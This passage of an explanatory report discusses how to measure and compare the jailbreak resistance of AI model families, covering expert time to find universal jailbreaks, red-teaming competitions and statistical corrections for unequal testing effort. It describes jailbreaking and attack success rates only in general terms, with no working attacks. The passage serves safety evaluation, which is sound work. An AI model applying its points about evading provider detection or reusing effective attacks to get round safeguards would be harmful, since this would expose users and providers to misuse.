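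Menon and Cheng have a good reason to count calls as well as computing power, since each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack and intervene. But they did not measure how often this happens, and attackers can run open models like these on their own machines, where no provider is watching. A better discount would use the actual probability of detection, which would have to be estimated for each provider. If a provider detects an attack with probability q on each call, independently of earlier calls, an attack that needs m calls goes undetected with probability (1 − q)ᵐ.

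### The time an expert needs

Measuring effort by attempts or computing power leaves out the work of inventing an attack. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In tests using requests about biological misuse, they took 10 minutes on one system, where a publicly known attack was enough, and more than seven hours on another released six months later, a 40-fold difference.

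Jailbreaking times also vary greatly among providers' latest models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, which covers this work, Davies says that some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. For one model, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. A ranking of providers by expert time could therefore depend heavily on which harm the testers chose.

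Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". Chance alone can produce large differences. Suppose that in each minute of work, an expert has the same small probability of breaking either of two systems. The second system will then take at least r times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + r). For a 42-fold difference (seven hours against 10 minutes), this is about 2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the Institute chose the pair because the contrast was so large. For a tenfold difference, such as five hours against 30 minutes, it is 9%. A ranking of providers would need several independent experts for each model.

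Neither the Institute's report nor the talk describes any control for the testers' growing skill or the order of testing. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. If the team had more experience when it tested the later system, the 40-fold difference understates how much harder that system was to break. When a team tests several current models in sequence, the last may look weaker only because the testers have had more practice.

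Alternating which model experts test first can correct for the effect of practice. Suppose models A and B would each take a fresh expert four hours, and practice on one halves the time needed for the other. An expert who starts with A will take four hours on A and two on B, while one who starts with B will take four hours on B and two on A. Both models then average three hours, so they correctly come out equal.

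This works only if practice on A helps with B as much as practice on B helps with A. That may not be the case, since attacks in the 2026 competition carried over well from the strongest model to weaker ones but poorly in the other direction. An expert who begins with the stronger model may therefore learn more that is useful for the weaker one. Testers can avoid this problem by counting only each expert's result on the first model they attack, but this requires more experts.

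Measuring effort to break does not remove attention bias, because even a fresh expert can use attacks that other people have published. The 10 minutes for the earlier system do not include the time someone else spent developing the public attack. That figure fairly describes how easily an expert could break the system on the day of the test. But a family that many people have studied will tend to have more public attacks, which may shorten its expert time. Testers could reduce this bias by separately reporting how long it takes to find an attack without using any published ones.

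### Public competitions

In a competition, the same group of people can test many models at once. One of the first large ones took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists 2,244 participants and eight developers whose models they tested. According to CyberScoop, the organisers hid the models' names and let participants choose which challenges to attempt.

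Hiding model names stops participants from choosing a model for its fame, but they may still choose one because it is easy to break. The prizes affect this choice. The 2025 competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had $171,800 in prizes, partly for the total number of successful attacks and partly for being first to break a model. Rewarding the total encourages participants to attack weak models, whereas rewarding the first success encourages them to attack models that no one has broken yet.

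The organisers of the 2026 competition took more care over names. Each participant saw a different set of random names in alphabetical order, and the first model on the list was the default, so the default was effectively random. The different names also made it harder for participants to tell each other which model to attack. But participants could switch models and scenarios freely and received immediate feedback, so they could soon find out for themselves which models were weak.

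Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's attack success rate and its number of attackers, which gives some support to their view that uneven attention did not determine the ranking. But the number of attackers does not measure how many attempts each one made or how skilled they were, and a small group of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, because participants spread their effort unevenly.

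The choice of scenario matters too. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through a graphical interface and 8.9% of the time when it used other tools, so its overall rate depends on how participants divided their attempts. Three other models could not process images and therefore did not face the graphical scenarios. Developers whose models were ranked, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, also helped design the scenarios, which could have favoured models they knew well.

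Models that join late face attackers who have already practised. Suppose attackers succeed on 2% of attempts in the first half of a competition and 6% in the second, with the same number of attempts in each half. A model present throughout will have an attack success rate of 4%, but an identical model that joins halfway will have a rate of 6%. The organisers of the 2025 competition added OpenAI's o3 late and acknowledge that this may have inflated its attack success rate. GPT-5.1 joined the 2026 competition only for its second main wave. The effect was probably smaller in that competition, because the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts on every model. For several models, though, successes came faster for a while after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective attack and were reusing it.

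### Random assignment, hidden names and secret tests

Organisers could assign participants to models at random, as in a clinical trial, to prevent them from choosing weak targets. No published ranking of named model families appears to have done this. Giving each participant a random default model is a step towards it, but the default loses much of its effect if participants can switch.

Assigning each person to a single model would work badly if a few experts find most of the attacks. With ten such experts and 13 models, about six models would have no expert on average. A better design would have everyone spend the same amount of time on every model, in a random order. The random order spreads the benefits of practice across the models, and differences in skill largely cancel because each participant attacks every model.

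Some participants will give up when a model resists every attempt. If organisers count only those who stay, that model's score will come mostly from the most determined attackers, and it will look more vulnerable than it is. Organisers should therefore keep everyone assigned to the model in the records and treat those who left early as censored, though people who leave out of frustration do not leave at random. An equal time limit may also be too short to break the strongest models, leaving several tied.

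The three competitions above hid model names, but an experienced participant may still recognise a model from the way it refuses. Organisers can check this by asking participants to guess which model they attacked. With 13 models, random guesses would be right about 8% of the time. If participants do much better than that, they can recognise some of the models, and a model's fame can still affect how hard they try.

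Keeping the test secret from developers prevents them from training on it. The organisers of the 2026 competition have published only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and none on any closed model. They test models on the full benchmark on request. But they have given each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. Anthropic, for example, can train a new Claude model against the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark is then no longer a secret test for Claude models, though it remains partly secret from developers that did not take part.

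Sharing attacks helps developers repair their models, so organisers could give developers half of the attacks and keep the rest secret for the next test. If a new model resists the disclosed half much better than the secret half, its developer has probably fixed particular attacks more than the underlying weakness. Attacks with almost the same wording would have to stay in the same half, because a developer who saw some of them would effectively have seen them all. The largest such group in the 2026 competition contained 63 attacks.

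Using new attacks also keeps a test secret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists further rounds of the competition in April, June, July and August 2026. Because the scenarios and the participants' skill change between rounds, one model's August score is not directly comparable with another's April score. Organisers could make the rounds easier to compare by including the same few open-weight models, with the same settings, in every round. Because these models do not change, if attackers succeed twice as often against all of them in August as in April, the attackers have improved or the scenarios have become easier. A similar increase for a new model would then not show that it is less safe than its predecessor.

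## Correcting for unequal effort after the data are in

Most published rankings come from tests without random assignment or strictly equal effort. Anyone who still wants to use these rankings can try to adjust the scores afterwards, with methods that statisticians, ecologists and drug regulators have developed for similar problems. Each method needs certain records and relies on an assumption that AI testing often violates. Adjusting for effort also can't help if the scores measure different things, such as harmful answers and leaked passwords, because what Chouldechova and colleagues call the estimands would still not be comparable.

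Suppose testers record 200 failures of family A and 40 of family B. These failures fall into 40 types for A and 18 for B, so A looks 2.2 times as flawed. Among A's types, 10 occurred once and 8 occurred twice, while among B's, 12 occurred once and 4 occurred twice. Testers averaged 10 attempts per failure on both families, so they made 2,000 attempts on A and 400 on B.

### Dividing by effort

The simplest correction divides the number of failures by the effort:

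rate = failures / effort.

If we measure effort by the number of attempts, both families have a failure rate of 10%, and the fivefold difference in failures disappears. This correction assumes that each attempt adds the same expected number of failures, which is reasonable if testers draw requests at random from a fixed set.

Dividing the number of failure types by the number of attempts overcorrects and makes heavily tested families look too safe, because testers find the common types early and later attempts mostly turn them up again. Even if two families were identical, the one with more attempts would have fewer types per attempt. For families A and B, the division gives 2.0 and 4.5 types per hundred attempts, so B now looks more than twice as flawed.

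AI researchers also divide findings by time. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports distinct, validated weaknesses found per unit of time, and uses this figure to judge a testing method that works within a fixed number of queries. The figure would have the same flaw as types per attempt if it were used to compare model families tested for different lengths of time.

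Hours of human work are also hard to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme in which outside testers tried to break an Anthropic safeguard. Nobody had recorded their hours, so the researchers divided time into blocks, counted the blocks in which each tester was active, and chose the block length that best matched the hours testers reported in a survey. They warn that testers may have overestimated their hours.

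Even the number of attempts can be uncertain. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) gave 12 models up to 198 reasoning problems each and excluded 60 of the 2,376 records because of errors in the testing software. Qwen2.5-32b lost 28 records, while five models lost none. Qwen's accuracy over all 198 problems could differ by 14 percentage points, depending on whether the 28 missing answers were right or wrong.

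Dividing incident counts by the number of users does not correct for attention bias, and it assumes that people use the products equally often. If one product's users have 50 conversations a week and another's have five, equal incident rates per user mean that the second product has ten times as many incidents per conversation.

### Reporting ratios from drug safety

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a medicine or what share of side effects doctors report. They can still compare the mix of reports. Let a be the number of reports of one side effect for the medicine and b the number of its other reports. Let c and d be the same numbers for all other medicines. The proportional reporting ratio is

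PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)].

In a hypothetical example, 300 incident reports name one chatbot and 30 of them concern self-harm, while 100 reports name other chatbots and five of those concern self-harm. The shares are 10% and 5%, so the ratio is 2. If fame made people three times as likely to report any incident involving the first chatbot, its self-harm reports and its total reports would both triple, and the ratio would stay the same. The number of users cancels out in the same way.

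The ratio assumes that attention affects all kinds of report equally, which is unlikely after a news story about a chatbot and self-harm. An increase in other kinds of report can also hide a problem. If the first chatbot received another 300 reports, all about copyright, the share about self-harm would fall to 5% and the ratio to 1.

More basically, the ratio compares only the mix of harms. If a chatbot caused twice as much harm of every kind per user as its rivals, every ratio would still be 1. These ratios therefore cannot rank model families by overall danger, and no published ranking of AI models appears to use them. Regulators use such ratios to decide which side effects to investigate, and they could serve the same purpose for AI incidents.

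### Comparing samples of equal size

Rarefaction estimates how many types testers would have found in a smaller sample. If a family has n failures, and nᵢ of them are of type i, the expected number of types in a random selection of m failures is

the sum over all types of 1 − C(n − nᵢ, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The fraction is the chance that the selection misses type i.

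To compare A with B, we reduce A's 200 failures to 40. The number of types that remain depends on how often each type occurred. Ten types occurred once and eight occurred twice, so the other 22 types account for 174 failures. If those 22 types were about equally common, 40 failures would include about 23 types, compared with B's 18. But if one type accounted for 111 failures and the other 21 for three each, 40 failures would include only about 16 types, and A would rank below B.

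This correction assumes that testers collected both samples in the same way, so that a random part of A's record resembles what a shorter test would have produced. It also equalises the number of failures rather than the number of attempts. A model that fails on 10% of attempts and one that fails on 0.1% could therefore have equally varied failures in samples of 40, although the first is far more dangerous. Testers should report the failure rate as well.

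Rarefaction is an established method in ecology that could help interpret existing results in AI testing, where it is seldom used. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tool that searches for a model's failures and groups them into clusters. Across the target models, the number of clusters correlated with the error rate at 0.864, which the paper takes as evidence that models with more errors have more diverse weaknesses. But in searches of similar length, a model with more errors also produces more failures to cluster, and a larger sample usually contains more types. If the correlation persisted after rarefaction, the paper's interpretation would be much more convincing.

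### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Rarefaction discards information about the heavily tested family. Ecologists can instead estimate what the smaller search missed. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) recounts how a naturalist named Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. By a method that Good and Toulmin published in 1956, the answer is

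118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

The signs alternate because the formula comes from a series expansion. If a species appears in the traps λ times on average in two years, the chance of missing it in the first two years and catching it in the next two is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)). Expanding the bracket gives e^(−λ)(λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). Apart from their signs, these terms are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice, three times and so on in two years, and the counts in Corbet's table estimate the totals of these chances over all species.

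A simpler formula estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of failures, the Good–Turing estimate is

U = f₁ / n.

If we remove one failure at random from the record, the probability that its type appears nowhere else is f₁/n, the fraction of failures whose type occurred only once. This probability is 10/200, or 5%, for A and 12/40, or 30%, for B, so the search of B is much less complete.

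The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound on the total number of types:

S = S_found + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If all types are equally common and each occurs λ times on average, the expected numbers of types seen zero, one and two times are proportional to 1, λ and λ²/2. The square of the second number divided by twice the third is then equal to the first, so f₁²/(2f₂) estimates the number of unseen types. If some types are much rarer than others, more of them remain unseen than the formula predicts, which is why Chao1 is a lower bound.

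| | Family A | Family B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Types found | 40 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Estimated total number of types (Chao1) | 46 | 36 | 1.3 |
| Chance that the next failure is a new type | 5% | 30% | 0.17 |

The correction removes most of A's apparent excess, but the remaining difference is highly uncertain. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 42 to 66 types for A and 22 to 90 for B. One more failure would lower B's estimate from 36 to 30 if it repeated a type seen only once, or raise it to 40 if it were a new type. The ratio of 1.3 is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because it divides one lower bound by another.

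Testers also have to choose an estimate that fits their question. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) considers how many new meanings would appear if a small sample of language model responses were extended. In its example, 21 meanings remain unseen, each with a probability of 1%, so five more responses would reveal only about one of them. Chao1 estimates the total number of meanings, so it gives far too high a figure for how many new ones those five responses would reveal.

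All these figures also depend on how testers define a type of failure. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* reports that the same category of failure is the most common in every model, and concludes that this result mostly reflects the classifier. If testers divide A's failures more finely than B's, A will have more types and more that occur only once. The same person or program should therefore sort the failures of both families.

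### The same formulas in software testing

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find flaws. He treated each input as an animal and each path through the program's code as a species.

In one experiment, he tested an image-reading library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the chance had fallen to about eight in ten million.

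The estimated total was less stable. Chao1 gave an estimate of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. The second estimate was only slightly below the 5,392 paths the fuzzer had found by the end of the week, and it correctly suggested that the search was nearly complete. In a larger experiment, Böhme ran ten tests of 100 hours on each of six programs and found the estimators reasonably accurate.

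Correcting for unequal effort is easier in software testing, because a fuzzer can run a million inputs in minutes and automatically identify each path. A team testing an AI model may have 40 failures that people have to sort by hand.

### When testers pursue promising leads

These formulas assume that the chance of finding each type stays about the same throughout the search. Human testers routinely violate this assumption because they try variations of requests that succeed and abandon approaches that fail.

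How testers follow up a success can change the estimates drastically. Suppose a team finds 18 types of failure, then reproduces each one once to confirm it. If the confirmations count as failures, every type has occurred exactly twice, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0% and Chao1 gives a total of 18, as if the search were complete. Now suppose the team finds the same 18 types in the same model but deliberately avoids types it has already found, so every failure is new. The Good–Turing estimate is then 100%. Chao1 gives about 163 types, using its separate formula for when no type has occurred twice, in which f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces f₁²/(2f₂).

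Böhme rules out using his framework for tools that avoid known paths in this way. The fuzzer in his experiments did something closer to pursuing leads, since it kept inputs that had found new paths and varied them. After about six hours on the image library, the count seemed to be levelling off near 3,000 paths, but then the fuzzer suddenly found many more. The formula could not have predicted this jump from the earlier data. An AI tester who discovers a new way to phrase requests may see a similar jump.

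*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer learns from its discoveries. An engineer who relies on them may stop a test that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The paper proposes new estimators for such searches, but they were designed for fuzzers, and a human tester's choices are much harder to model.

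As new discoveries become rarer, they give the fuzzer less feedback, so the bias shrinks over time. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan, without results, for testing a proposed rule that the estimates become reliable once f₁ has fallen to f₂. By this rule, A (f₁ = 10, f₂ = 8) would be close to a reliable estimate and B (f₁ = 12, f₂ = 4) would not.

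One alternative is to have two teams search the same model separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ types, with m in common, the estimated total is

S = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one team finds 30 types and the other finds 20, with six in common, the estimate is 100 types in total. The formula uses only whether each team found a type, not how often. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all types are about equally easy to find. If both teams start with the same published attacks, they will have more types in common and the estimate will be too low.

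Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that separate searches overlap very little. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) each year. If the same is true of AI models, most lists of known weaknesses are far from complete, and estimates of the total will be very imprecise.

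Some researchers have applied these estimators to AI. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of the Good–Turing method to estimate how many mathematical theorems a language model could produce beyond those already in its output. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the probability of encountering a kind of failure that testing has missed. It notes that an earlier 2026 paper applied the Good–Turing formula directly to AI evaluation, but for a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who checks that estimate repeatedly and stops when it looks low will tend to stop when it is too low by chance. The new estimator remains valid however often the tester checks it.

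*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* also explains why the source of the test inputs matters. Software testers usually want to cover a program's behaviour evenly, whereas developers of AI systems want to cover what users will do after release. B's 30% is the chance of a new type if the same testers continue in the same way. The chance could be much higher or lower for requests from the public.

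### Pooling families

A family with few tests can have an extreme failure rate by chance. A hierarchical model reduces this noise by pulling each family's rate towards the average of all families, and it pulls hardest on families with the least data. In a simple version, the estimate for a family with x failures in n tests is

(x + Mμ) / (n + M),

where μ is the average failure rate and M is the strength of the pull. The formula adds M imaginary tests with an average result to each family's record. The model estimates M from how much the families differ, so if they are all similar, M is large.

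If μ is 5% and M is 50, a family's true rate typically differs from the average by about three percentage points.

| Family | Failures and tests | Measured rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinly tested | 4 of 20 | 20% | 9.3% |
| Heavily tested | 240 of 2,000 | 12% | 11.8% |

Pooling reverses the order. The new order can be the right one, because small samples often give misleading failure rates. If ten families all had a true failure rate of 5% and testers ran 20 tests on each, there would be a 15% chance that at least one family had four or more failures.

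But if the thinly tested family really fails 20% of the time, pooling has hidden the most dangerous family in the ranking. The method assumes that, before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect this family to differ from the others. That assumption is doubtful if testers ran few tests because the developer restricted access, or because the family is new and its safety training is unusual. With only six to ten families, it is also hard to estimate from the data how much families differ, so the choice of M may depend largely on the statistician's assumptions.

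In safety decisions, missing a dangerous family is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Testers should therefore publish the unpooled result and its upper limit alongside the pooled estimate. For four failures in 20 tests, the 95% upper limit is about 40%, which is a good reason to test the family further before ranking it.

AI researchers already use pooling, but mostly for other comparisons. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools results across test items to estimate one model's performance on a task. It recommends this especially when some items have more responses than others, as happens when testers stop early on items with consistent results. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools related subject areas within a model and allows for uncertainty about the starting assumptions.

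*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without pooling to the results of a trial in which novices attempted five biology tasks with or without AI help. It chose a pooled model for its better predictions of held-out data. The same check is less helpful for ranking six families, because the family of most concern may be unlike the other five.

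### Weighting by the chance of being tested

Survey researchers often correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to people whom they were unlikely to include. If a group has N members, and πᵢ is the chance that member i is tested, the estimated average is

(1/N) × the sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over the tested members,

where yᵢ is the member's score.

Suppose a model family has ten well-known versions that fail on 5% of requests and ten obscure ones that fail on 15%. Testers examine each well-known version with probability 0.8 and each obscure one with probability 0.2. They will typically test eight well-known versions and two obscure ones, whose failure rates average 7%. The weighted estimate is (8 × 5%/0.8 + 2 × 15%/0.2)/20, or 10%, the true average across all 20 versions.

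This works if the probabilities are known, as they would be if an organiser had drawn the versions at random. For published results, someone has to estimate the probabilities from features such as popularity and release date. If testers also chose versions because of private warnings that they were unsafe, the weights will not remove that bias. Small probabilities are also a problem, because a version with a 1% chance of being tested counts as 100 versions, so one odd result can determine the family's score.

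The method fails for versions or families that had no chance of being tested, because the formula would have to divide by a probability of zero. Giving extra weight to Claude and GPT results cannot reveal how an untested Qwen model behaves, unless we assume that it behaves like Claude and GPT models. Incident counts have the same problem with incidents that nobody could have noticed, such as failures on a private computer without logs.

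No published risk ranking of model families appears to use this weighting. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) addresses the related problem of estimating a language model's quality when only a few, unrepresentative users leave ratings. It uses hierarchical models instead of simple weights. According to the paper, a basic model sometimes predicts the observed feedback better than the best correction does, yet still gets the true quality wrong. A good fit to the observed data therefore doesn't prove that a correction for missing data has worked.

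### Limits and ranges instead of single ranks

When the data can't support a correction, testers can still report how high the risk might be. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.) A family with no failures in 50 tests could therefore have a failure rate of up to about 6%. A family with three failures in 3,000 tests has an upper limit of about 0.26%, so the evidence for its safety is much stronger.

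The limit assumes that the tests are independent, resemble the use in question and reveal every failure. If the judge misses 40% of failures, the limit rises to 3/(0.6n). Each limit also applies to only one family. For ten families, the chance that all ten 95% limits hold may be only 60%. Using 5.3/n instead of 3/n keeps the chance that at least one limit is wrong at about 5%.

For an adaptive search, even this 3/n limit may be too low. Böhme and colleagues argue that nobody can directly estimate the remaining risk in such a search, so they use the chance of finding a new path as an upper bound. In the test of the image library, no input had crashed the program in 24 hours of testing, so any crashing input would have had to follow a new path. The estimated chance of a new path was 95/n, about 30 times the 3/n limit.

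The intervals can also give each family a range of ranks. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference between two models only if their intervals do not overlap. Under this rule, a family's best rank is one plus the number of families whose intervals lie entirely below its own. Its worst rank is the total number of families minus the number whose intervals lie entirely above its own. In the example below, rank 1 is the safest.

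| Family | Failures and tests | 95% interval | Rank by measured rate | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 of 50 | 0–7.1% | 1 | 1–4 |
| D | 10 of 2,000 | 0.2–0.9% | 2 | 1–2 |
| E | 60 of 2,000 | 2.3–3.8% | 3 | 2–3 |
| F | 12 of 100 | 6.4–20.0% | 4 | 3–4 |

Family C comes first by measured rate, but it could belong anywhere in the ranking. The upper limit of its interval is slightly higher than 3/n because these intervals leave 2.5% at each end. The rule is cautious because, for two equally precise scores, non-overlapping 95% intervals require a difference about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary 5% significance test does. *Don't Pass@k* suggests collecting more samples until the intervals are narrow enough, which would narrow C's interval the most.

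These ranges describe only sampling error. If testers used weak attacks on D and strong ones on E, the ranges will be narrow, but the ranking may still be wrong.

### What testers need to record

All of these corrections require a count of how many times testers found each type of weakness, which a database that lists each weakness once doesn't provide. Treating each entry as a single failure would make every type look rare, and Chao1 would greatly overestimate the total number of types.

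| Correction | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Failures per attempt or hour | All attempts and working time, including unsuccessful and excluded attempts |
| Rarefaction, Good–Turing and Chao1 | The type of every failure, including repeats, with confirmations marked separately |
| Adjustment for testers who pursue leads | The order of attempts, who made them and which earlier result prompted each one |
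| Pooling | Results for each version and group of requests, not just an overall score |
| Weighting | How testers chose each model, and which others they could have chosen |
| Survival curves for unbroken requests | When and why testers stopped |
| Correction for judge errors | The judge's verdicts and a hand-checked sample from each family |

Current standards require some of this. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, though they say it could easily extend to areas such as hacking.

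Under STREAM, reports should give the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to get the model's best performance. They should also give the number of runs, the uncertainty of the scores and results under alternative conditions. If a model does the grading, the report should name it and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automatic grader. Many of the criteria give partial credit for basic information and full credit for more detail.

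These details would reveal some of the unfair comparisons. McCaslin and colleagues point out that for its report on o3, OpenAI changed the questions in a published biology test from multiple choice to open answers. It did this to make the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who compared o3's score with another model's score on the original test could reach the wrong conclusion.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which was published after all three. The paper covers these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so they are probably better than the typical report.

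STREAM assesses how well a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are, and it was not designed for ranking model families. Its checklist has no item for the hours people spent on a model, the full record of attempts or how testers chose their targets. McCaslin and colleagues describe two other proposals that come closer to recording effort. Audit Cards would report limits on the evaluators' resources, such as computing power and access to data, and a checklist for capability tests includes the computing budget.

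Publishing a full record of attempts could help people misuse the models, since it would include the attacks that worked. Under STREAM, developers can give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. They could handle attack records the same way. The numbers needed for Good–Turing and Chao1 are less sensitive, because the total number of failures and the number of types seen once or twice do not reveal how any attack works.
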